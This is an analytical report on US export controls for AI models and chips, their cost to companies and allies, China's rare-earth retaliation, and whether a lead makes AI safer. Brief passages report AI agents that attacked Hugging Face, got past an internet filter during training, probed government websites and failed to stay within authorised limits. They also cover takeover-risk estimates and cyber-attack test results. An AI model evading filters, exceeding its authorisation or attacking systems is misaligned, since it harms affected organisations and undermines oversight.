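The order made no exception for allies at first. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). About 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in energy, water, health and telecoms systems. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* names France, Germany, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among those countries. More than 120 security specialists signed an open letter against the order.

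Leaders of the G7 democracies met in France three days after the letter. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that Washington had recognised the danger of such models but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could switch it off at any moment (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi shared the concern. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give approved countries or companies access to the best American models, but the summit ended without an agreement.

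Some Europeans read the episode more mildly. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate or disproportionate response to a security problem, but wasn't a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The events support him on intent, since American customers also lost access to the models and the controls lasted less than three weeks. But foreign users still have to plan for Washington's ability to cut off their access, whatever its intent was this time.

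Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to GPS. Europe built Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, because Washington could deny it GPS in a crisis. Few countries could build a rival to Mythos, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper protection, such as negotiated guarantees of access, control over the computers that run the models, and open models as a backup. But the best open models are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict future ones. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) thinks the ban made those models more attractive to European and Asian customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

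These reactions matter for any coalition that shares AI among its members, as Amodei proposes. The June order denied allies something his plan would offer them as a reason to join.

### Giving defenders a head start

Attacking software and repairing it both start with finding a flaw, so whoever has the better model first can find flaws to exploit or fix before others catch up. This makes strong cyber abilities an advantage even without any wider effect on the economy. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders this head start through Project Glasswing, which provided Mythos Preview to a group of technology companies, banks and maintainers of widely used software, but not to the public.

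Defenders can share the benefit of finding flaws more easily than attackers can. When a company repairs a flaw in a browser or an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries without access to the model. Mozilla said it had fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos found in its Firefox browser. In May Anthropic reported on a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious in open-source software. Reviewers confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. These are strong results, but Anthropic chose what to publish, and a count of flaws doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented.

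Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Many hospitals, local governments and small firms run old systems and lack the staff to install updates quickly, so they gain little when a bank's security team gets a new model. Attackers can also study an update to find the flaw it fixes, then attack organisations that haven't installed it.

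Defenders may have only a few months to use their head start. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 16 July, just over three months after Glasswing began. British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. It lagged much further on the harder task of writing working exploits for a browser component, where the best closed models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure what they could do, so ordinary customers would get less help from them. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can use all of its abilities, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in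 the test.

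## What the controls cost companies and allies

The June order on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, but the controls on chips and chipmaking tools have cost companies sales for years and led allied governments to restrict their own exporters. China has responded with controls on rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers elsewhere buy mostly from Chinese refineries.

### Nvidia's and ASML's sales in China

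Nvidia sorts its sales by the country where each customer has its headquarters. These figures come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*:

| Financial year ending | Sales to Chinese customers | All sales | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

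All three years in the table came after the October 2022 rules, so it can't show what those rules cost. But Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers doubled in the year to January 2025, when it could sell the H20 without a licence. Until then, the controls had probably changed which chips Nvidia sold in China more than how much it earned there.

The clearest loss came in April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence for the H20. Nvidia (2025) had sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders that no longer had buyers. Alpha Spread, a financial data site, reports that Nvidia couldn't ship another $2.5 billion worth. Management estimated at the time that China's market for AI chips was worth about $50 billion. Washington began issuing licences in July, but Nvidia reported no H20 sales to China for the quarter ending that month (Fortune,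 2025). Lilly, in *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars*, quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that the first small approvals for the H200 had also brought in no revenue, and that she didn't know whether China would let any of the chips in.

Nvidia's total sales rose by $85.4 billion in the year to January 2026, even though its sales to Chinese customers fell by $5.4 billion. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and the company expected about $130 billion in the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China.

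Chinese factories stocked up on ASML's machines after the United States introduced its controls, and China's share of ASML's equipment sales more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that CSIS found the same pattern at American and Japanese toolmakers. Three leading companies' sales in China grew faster than their sales elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, probably because Chinese factories bought early.

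Earlier sales to China reduced later demand, and sales there have begun to fall at ASML and American toolmakers. Lam Research expects China's share of its revenue to fall from 43 per cent in the first quarter of its 2026 financial year to under 30 per cent. Applied Materials expects to lose $600 million to $710 million in China in its 2026 financial year, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment*. Some of the decline comes from Beijing's own policy, which now requires Chinese chipmakers to buy half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. The Next Web estimates that this requirement puts about $18 billion a year in American sales at risk.

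The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales at risk, of which servicing accounts for only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, has said a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. That would be more than €4.5 billion, based on 2025 revenue. His estimate presumably includes lost sales of new machines, which Chinese factories wouldn't buy if nobody could maintain them.

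### Share prices, jobs and research

The broadest study of what controls cost American companies is Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published. The economists looked at each date between 2010 and 2022 on which BIS added a Chinese company to the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They then followed the American companies that supplied it, 156 in all. To separate the effect of a listing from ordinary market movements, they calculated:

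abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movements

In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares did 2.5 per cent worse than expected, which amounts to $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total. Over the following years, the suppliers' revenue fell 8.6 per cent and their employment 6.6 per cent compared with similar companies. Banks also lent them less and charged them more. Their spending on buildings and equipment didn't fall significantly.

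Part of the damage came from suppliers doing more than the law required. They were 50 to 75 per cent more likely to drop Chinese customers that weren't on any list, and they found far fewer new customers in China. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that these customers would resell goods to listed companies or be listed themselves. The suppliers didn't replace the lost business in America or allied countries within three years. The listed Chinese companies adjusted faster by finding new suppliers at home.

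The $130 billion is a one-time loss of market value, measured over a few weeks. Nvidia alone lost more than four times as much in one day in January 2025, after DeepSeek's release. The suppliers' lower revenue and employment are stronger evidence of lasting harm, because the study follows the suppliers for three years.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* seems to contradict these findings. It covers the 30 large chip companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index and uses managers' statements to investors to identify which ones the controls affected. It compares research spending in the two years before and after each set of rules. After Huawei's listing in 2019, spending rose by about 30 per cent at both affected and unaffected companies. After the October 2022 rules, it rose by 68 per cent at affected companies and 27 per cent at the others.

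The two studies mostly measure different things. A company can lose sales and jobs and still protect its research budget, which fits the New York Fed's finding that investment held up. The New York Fed paper also covers every industry, while the 2022 rules hit makers of AI chips and the tools to produce them, just as American cloud companies began buying as many of the chips as they could get. CSIS gives the AI boom as its first explanation, then adds government subsidies, close ties with customers such as TSMC, and large profits from dominant market positions.

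Crosignani and colleagues compare each supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry, while CSIS compares companies that sold into the AI boom with chip companies that mostly didn't. The difference between CSIS's 68 and 27 per cent therefore largely reflects the boom. Its sample also includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, which leaves out any that had shrunk too much to belong. CSIS's figures make a large cut in research unlikely, but they can't show whether Nvidia would have spent even more with full access to China. The New York Fed paper is better evidence of what a listing costs an ordinary supplier, though most of its data predate the chip rules.

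ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) models a much more extreme case, in which American chip sales to China end suddenly and completely. American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion between them, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. No government is proposing such a break, but Crosignani and colleagues found a similar problem in their data. When Washington barred American sales to a Chinese company, that company's suppliers in allied countries earned more. Controls that allies don't share can therefore cost American companies business without denying China much.

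### What four allies gave up

The Netherlands gave up EUV sales to China in 2019 and some DUV sales from 2023, when Japan also began requiring export licences for many of its chipmaking tools. In return, both countries kept control of their own licensing, and Washington exempted them from its direct product rule for tools in December 2024. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says they often acted discreetly to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation.

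CSIS also says that neither government can restrict goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member agreement on exports with both civilian and military uses. That seems too strong, since both countries' 2023 controls went beyond the Wassenaar list. But CSIS is right that widening these controls would need legislative work in each country, which takes longer than an order from BIS.

South Korea and Taiwan had less room to bargain because their chip factories use American tools, which brings their chips under the US foreign direct product rule. Washington did not exempt them from its December 2024 controls. Samsung and SK Hynix lost the right to sell high-bandwidth memory freely to China, and TSMC had already lost Huawei's business in 2020.

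Seoul's main concern is the memory factories that Samsung and SK Hynix own in China. Until the end of 2025, both companies had standing permission to bring American tools into these plants. Washington then replaced it with one-year approvals. The factories can keep running, but having to reapply each year makes investing in them risky and gives Washington a regular opportunity to demand something in return.

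### How allies received the 150-day deadline

The MATCH Act would replace this bargaining with a deadline, set at 150 days in the Senate's version. Washington would then apply its own controls to the companies of any ally that hadn't adopted similar ones.

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten and Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma lobbied against the bill in Washington, and Germany has objected too. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures "are unacceptable between partners" (reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant*, 2026). According to Zhang, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on stopping the bill. The Dutch government prefers to decide case by case which machines ASML may sell or service.

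Europeans also object that the US asks more of them than of American companies. While Congress was considering a ban on servicing ASML's machines in China, BIS was approving H200 sales to Alibaba and Tencent. "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense," said Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament. The November rule on rented computing power and Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments have weakened this objection, but the policy of considering H200 licences case by case remains in force.

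Trust between the allies is low for other reasons. Washington has imposed tariffs on European goods and, as CSIS notes, repeatedly threatened to invade a NATO ally. Russia worries European governments more than China does, and many of them doubt that the United States shares this priority. CSIS also reports that BIS has lost many of the specialists who negotiated earlier agreements, so it may struggle to use the 150 days well even where an ally is willing.

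John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argues that the Netherlands shares the American interest in the controls. He expects Beijing to use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. That is plausible, but it would take years, and ASML would lose sales to China immediately.

Washington's threat to cut off ASML also has limits. ASML needs American components, including the light source for its EUV machines, but Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plant need ASML's machines, so cutting it off would stop American chipmakers from expanding. Fines and denied licences for particular shipments are more credible threats, and ASML would probably comply with American rules to avoid them even if the Dutch government said it didn't have to.

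CSIS points out that controls could raise memory prices for chip buyers everywhere by cutting output at China's two main memory companies, CXMT and YMTC, which rely heavily on ASML's tools. Memory was already scarce in 2026, and prices rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter. CXMT has about a tenth of the DRAM market, so the effect would be noticeable but smaller than that of AI demand.

### Countries outside the core group

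Countries that control no step in the chip supply chain mostly accept or decline the terms Washington offers. Of these, the Gulf states have done best because they have money and electricity. In 2024 G42, the leading Emirati AI company, agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested in it. The United Arab Emirates later got an agreement for 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, and Qatar followed in November 2026. Both had to accept American conditions on security and on who may use the chips.

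India would have had a quota under the Diffusion Framework, but it isn't on the list of countries that need licences now. The November 2026 rule added Malaysia and Brazil to that list. Malaysia has more to lose because Chinese companies had reserved much of Southeast Asia's data-centre capacity for years ahead, and the rule threatens that income as well as the supply of chips. Washington still invites these countries to buy complete American systems through its export programme, even though it treats them as possible routes for smuggling.

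There is little sign yet that the controls are pushing other countries towards Chinese chips. In May 2025, days after the US warned about Huawei's Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 of them. Her office withdrew the statement the next day. Huawei can't meet demand in China, so it has few chips to export. Chinese models are easier to adopt, because anyone can download them and run them on whatever chips they have. Countries that find American technology expensive or unreliable are likely to turn to Chinese models long before Chinese chips.

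### Rare earths, China's own chokepoint

Rare earths are fairly common, but they occur mixed together and are so chemically alike that separating them takes hundreds of steps. The work is dirty and brings in little money, so most other countries left it to China. Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) puts China's share at 60 per cent of mining and 91 per cent of refining. China also makes 94 per cent of the magnets that contain rare earths, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). Electric cars, wind turbines and missiles need small amounts of two rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, to keep their magnets working at high temperatures.

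China's rare earths are easier to replace than ASML's EUV machines, because other countries have refined rare earths before and could do so again, while only ASML knows how to build an EUV machine. But new refineries take years to build, and a factory without magnets stops within weeks. In May 2025, a month after China's first rare earth controls, Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it couldn't get enough magnets. Chip controls work much more slowly, because the chips that China already has keep running.

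Beijing introduced its controls in three rounds:

| Control | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but exporters still need licences and can't supply the US military |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |
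| Licences for five more rare earths and some processing technology, battery and graphite materials, with reach over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's first round of controls on mineral exports followed the December 2024 American restrictions on HBM and chipmaking tools, and most observers saw it as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The second came after Trump's tariffs. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the third copied the American direct product rule by claiming authority over goods made abroad.

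China's rare earth controls have changed American policy. Washington lifted its 2025 restrictions on chip design software as part of a deal over rare earths, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that resuming sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China was part of the same negotiations. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, Washington suspended the rule and Beijing suspended its third round of controls.

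The half-ownership rule shows how allies can get caught between the United States and China. It covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because its Chinese owner was on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of the company, partly because of American pressure over the rule. China retaliated against Nexperia, which led to shutdowns at Honda's factories in Mexico, among other effects.

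China has since made it harder for foreign companies to obey American rules. In April 2026 it published regulations on supply chain security that let more than 15 government bodies act against companies they consider harmful to China's supply chains. In other decrees that year, it threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML stopped servicing Chinese machines under the MATCH Act, it could face those penalties.

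The truce has survived so far. On 9 November 2026 Beijing extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls by two months. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over Washington's rule on rented computing power, which took effect on 19 November, but on 24 November the ministry extended the minerals suspension as well. China's threat to cut off rare earths has not stopped the United States from tightening chip controls. Beijing may be holding back because carrying out the threat would use up its leverage, and each cut-off encourages other countries to open mines and refineries. It was also still negotiating for a longer trade deal, and Xi was due to meet Trump again in Miami in mid-December.

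The truce between the United States and China will come under more strain in the next few weeks. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and China said it reserved the right to respond. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the president could sign the defence act containing the MATCH Act shortly before then. Trump says the United States will catch up with China in rare earths within 10 months, but Freedom Bunker expects China to dominate the supply chain until at least 2030.

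### Costs set against benefits

Nobody can put a price on a lead in AI, so the controls' costs and benefits can be only partly compared. The $130 billion that American suppliers lost in market value between 2010 and 2022 comes to about $10 billion a year. The United States spends roughly a trillion dollars a year on defence, so the Entity List listings would have been worth that cost if they cut defence spending by about 1 per cent. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) find that being added to the list significantly reduces a foreign company's revenue, employment and assets. But a study that CEPA cites found that controls between 2007 and 2019 led some Chinese technology companies to produce more high-quality innovations, which would reduce the controls' benefit over time.

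Restricting chip exports costs the United States unusually little while chips are scarce. When Nvidia can't send an H200 to Shanghai, it sells the chip to a customer elsewhere, so China loses the computing power and Nvidia still gets paid. If supply overtakes demand, every chip refused to China will be a lost sale, and pressure to loosen the rules will grow.

The cost of controls on chipmaking tools depends on whether they target sales or servicing. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new machines would cost ASML sales at once but barely slow these two companies before about 2029. Without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories' output of working chips would begin to suffer within 12 to 18 months. If the lower estimate of ASML's servicing revenue is right, stopping service would set China back more for each dollar lost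 than stopping sales. Dassen's higher estimate makes the difference smaller, and China might learn to maintain the machines itself. The Senate's bill would require licences to service machines at designated Chinese factories, and officials would have a policy of denying them, so the rule would work much like a ban. Eastland reports a late change from a ban to a permission requirement, which would matter only if officials no longer had to follow that policy.

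None of these comparisons includes the effects of retaliation. The New York Fed and CSIS studies cover companies that sell technology to China, but not carmakers such as Ford and Honda, which had to stop production because of a dispute over other companies' products.

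## Whether a lead makes AI safer or more democratic

The costs to companies and allies are worth bearing only if a lead in AI does some good. Supporters of chip controls hope that a lead would give democracies time to make AI safe and more bargaining power with China, and would let elected governments control the most powerful technology. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on the first two hopes. The third depends more on values and on what elected governments do with AI at home.

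### Would the leader spend its lead on caution?

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei saw no good use for the time because models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone. He compares looking for those dangers in the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he now wants "an extra year or two". He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

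He wrote that in September 2026, so the danger could arrive between March and September 2027. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, democracies don't have the longer lead until 2028, so they would have to start slowing down with their current lead of about six months.

AI companies slowed down briefly in 2026, after accidents. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

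In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India said the cause was an agent that had got past an internet filter during training, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

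These cases show that a company will stop when its own systems misbehave. They are weaker evidence that a company would carry out a planned slowdown of a year or more. The August pauses lasted weeks, and the companies attributed them to faults in their systems and safeguards and did not mention how far behind China was.

A national lead also doesn't protect a company from its nearest competitor, which is usually another American company. Even if China were two years behind, OpenAI would lose customers to Anthropic by pausing alone. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, and would keep going if it had no significant lead over a competitor. That supports the idea that a lead makes caution easier, but it concerns a lead over other companies.

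Amodei proposes that companies in democracies agree on limits together. He concedes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. President Trump has so far offered little support. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology but added that "we have to be careful" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

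The Trump administration has given safety some attention. In September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promotes internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Amodei wants a lead so that democracies can give up some of it to be more cautious. Trump treats the lead as the goal, so he counts any rule that shortens it as a loss. A longer lead would therefore not produce caution by itself. Caution would also require a law that binds all the American companies, or a president who wanted such a law.

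### What a lead of months or years would buy

In comments on an earlier Amodei essay in 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, put the chance that AI systems with the wrong goals take power from humans at about 40 per cent. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, he would still expect a risk of around 20 per cent. He thinks a lead of two or three years, used well for safety, would substantially lower the risk, but he doesn't expect anyone to have one.

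He reasons that today's methods for training and supervising AI wouldn't work on systems far more capable than people. Such systems could act in ways humans can't understand even after a long investigation. Making them safe would take major research advances, which AI itself might help produce. In three months, a company can fix known faults but probably can't invent and test a new approach to the whole problem.

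The percentages are one person's judgement, and the difference between 40 and 20 doesn't measure the value of three months, because the first figure covers every way the future might go while the second assumes that a company relatively concerned about safety is ahead. But if his argument is right, extending the lead from six months to nine would help only a little, and democracies would need a longer lead than any they have had over China since 2023.

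Greenblatt also considers using a lead in compute directly for safety research. If democracies had ten times as much compute as China, they could use one-tenth of it to make models more capable, which would match China's effort, and the rest for safety research. He thinks this would probably allow a moderate slowdown, but the gain could be small at the most important moment, when AI does most of the research.

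Suppose a cut in compute makes progress three times slower. If the dangerous stage of development would have lasted a year at full speed, it now lasts three, and researchers gain two years. If AI has sped up research so much that the stage would have lasted a month, the same cut gains them only two months.

Theft could remove even that, because the leader's extra safety work would do nothing to make a stolen copy safe in a rival's hands.

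Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, thinks democracies have a larger lead than Amodei believes and can slow down more, especially if the lead is judged by whether China would push the frontier much further after catching up. Matching an existing model is easier than building the next one, particularly with distillation. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, slowing American progress would slow China too, and democracies could slow down by more than the number of months they are ahead.

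Evidence could eventually settle some of this. If Chinese laboratories kept improving at the same rate during a long American pause, Mowshowitz would be wrong, but the pauses of 2026 were too short to tell.

### Do chip controls help or hinder talks with China?

Anthropic wants democracies to lead in AI so that they can shape the rules for it. The record of talks doesn't clearly show whether pressure makes China more willing to discuss safety, as the company hopes, or makes China race harder, as the company's critics expect.

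| Date | American chip policy | Result of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Strict controls, with more to follow in December | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons |
| October 2025, Busan | Washington suspends its half-ownership rule | Truce on tariffs and minerals |
| September 2026, Washington | Washington allows H200 sales under licence | Channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue |
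| November 2026, Shenzhen | New limits on rented computing power | Spoken understanding that humans take part in major military decisions |

The 2024 agreement came two years after the first chip controls, so controls don't make agreement on AI impossible. But it was a narrow promise that required little of either side, since neither government had announced plans to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

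China's Commerce Ministry described the US-China AI dialogue of September 2026 as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Both men also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt work on safety.

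The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the US and Chinese governments to use the session to discuss losing control of AI and ways to slow its development, but they agreed only to tell each other about serious incidents. When the White House announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", it said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). United Daily News reported that the next session would be on 27 November.

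The rule on rented computing power strained this process. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals. The Commerce Department announced the rule three days before Trump and Xi met. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council said export controls upset Beijing "practically more than anything else right now other than maybe Taiwan". Xinhua reported that China's Foreign Ministry complained that the rule went against the two sides' common understandings.

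Xi nevertheless gave Trump an unusually warm welcome, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and saw Trump as its best hope. If so, the controls gave Beijing a reason to keep talking, which lends some support to Anthropic's argument.

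But Beijing gave up little on AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding on military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. They also haven't said which operations count as major or how much a human would have to do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. That is a reason to want firm limits and to doubt that Beijing would accept them.

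Washington has also used its leverage on other issues, including rare earths in 2025. In Shenzhen, Trump planned to ask Xi to do more for American farmers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. None of these accounts mentions an American offer to loosen chip controls in return for limits on AI development. Washington hasn't asked for large concessions on safety, so the idea that strength brings them remains mostly untested.

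Relations have worsened somewhat since the summit. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry complained again about the November rule, and about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*). The day before, it explained new export licences for robots and their components, which start on 29 December (UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026)). The ministry cited national security, and the licences may be unrelated to chips.

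*The Window Before the Workarounds*, an essay from China Focus at the University of California San Diego, presents safety talks as more promising than trade pressure. It argues that tariffs and export controls failed to discipline American companies in China because their business ties there were too deep. Only about two dozen laboratories work at the frontier of AI, most of them with ties to their governments, so officials need cooperation from fewer companies. The essay predicts that this cooperation will become harder to get as commercial networks grow. The small number of laboratories would make an agreement easier to enforce, but it doesn't give the American or Chinese government a reason to sign one.

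Greenblatt thinks that verifying an agreement would be harder than verifying the easiest arms control treaties, but possible. His simplest example is a deal in which each side destroys a large fraction of its compute. If the US had 16 times as much compute as China and both destroyed 90 per cent, the US would still have 16 times as much. China would be agreeing to stay behind, so it would probably want something in return, such as access to chips or chipmaking tools. The US could therefore use its lead to bargain only if it were willing to give up some of it.

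He also dislikes Amodei's talk of using overwhelming power against authoritarian countries instead of offering them a share in the outcome, because he thinks it encourages them to race. No one can observe how Beijing would have behaved without such talk, but offering it a share would show whether that changes anything.

### Power inside democracies

Even if a lead helped democracies deal with China, their own governments and companies could misuse it. Anthropic fears that AI would let autocrats do without people who might refuse orders, and that concern applies to elected governments too. A president who wanted to ignore a court or an election result would need fewer willing people if AI could handle surveillance and fighting.

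In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei lists fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy as tools for seizing or keeping power. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with strong AI industries, and also about AI companies, including his own. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people completely unacceptable, but finds autonomous weapons harder to judge because they can also defend a democracy.

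Those fears explain the limits on autonomous weapons and bulk data purchases in his coalition plan. But restricting chips and model weights leaves the best AI with fewer companies, most of them in one country. This makes the AI easier to keep out of Beijing's reach, but also easier for one government to control. In June 2026, an order that Congress had no part in led Anthropic to switch off its best models.

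Dave Karpf worries more about the companies. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but points out that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf especially objects to the plan to place outside evaluators inside each company. He argues that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he says, evaluators would earn far less than the engineers beside them and might hope for a job at the company they were checking. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

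Amodei has since moved towards part of this criticism. His November proposal would legally require outside evaluators and limit the speed of development to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. He now says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants individual states to be free to pass stricter laws. But Mowshowitz reports that evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. That supports Karpf's view that voluntary oversight lasts only as long as it is convenient.

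Karpf's central question, who should set the pace of AI, would remain even if the evaluators did their job well. Amodei says that society must have a say, and that slowing down would give people time to deliberate. Some elected politicians want to go much further than he does. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A democracy that did so might give up its lead. Someone who values the lead because it protects self-government should accept that result, while someone who mainly fears Chinese power might not.

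### Who decides which states qualify

Amodei's coalition would admit countries that reject AI-powered repression, so someone has to decide which countries do. The simplest arrangement is for the founding members to vote, but they would be judging their own suppliers. The Netherlands has the only maker of EUV machines and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the coalition could hardly expel either, whatever its government did. The United States would be even harder to expel, although by Amodei's account it doesn't yet meet the standards.

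American practice so far suggests that money and security would outweigh democracy. Freedom House, an American organisation that assesses countries' political rights and civil liberties, rated Brazil "free" in 2025 and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates "not free". Yet the November 2026 rule imposed licence requirements on advanced chips for Brazil, while Qatar and the Emirates have agreements for large supplies. Washington's reasons for this differ from those that would justify a coalition of democracies.

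An independent index would be more consistent, but it would exclude useful partners. Freedom House rates India, one of the countries Washington most wants on its side, only "partly free". The index would also need to measure AI surveillance, since a country can hold fair elections and still use AI to watch its citizens, but governments usually keep such programmes secret.

Inspectors could check some conduct directly, such as whether police use facial recognition on crowds or whether agencies buy location data. They would need access to intelligence services, which even close allies rarely grant each other. The coalition would also need a way to respond when a member changes, because an election can bring in a new government while the country's chips still work.

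Researchers can find out which governments misuse AI and whether the prospect of getting chips persuades any of them to stop. But they can't determine how much abuse at home is worth risking to reduce the danger from Beijing, or whether an undemocratic partner with American chips is better than an undemocratic rival without them. Those judgements depend on how much someone values freedom in their own country, freedom elsewhere and protection from war. Citizens of the Netherlands, India and Qatar have no reason to weigh these values as Washington does.
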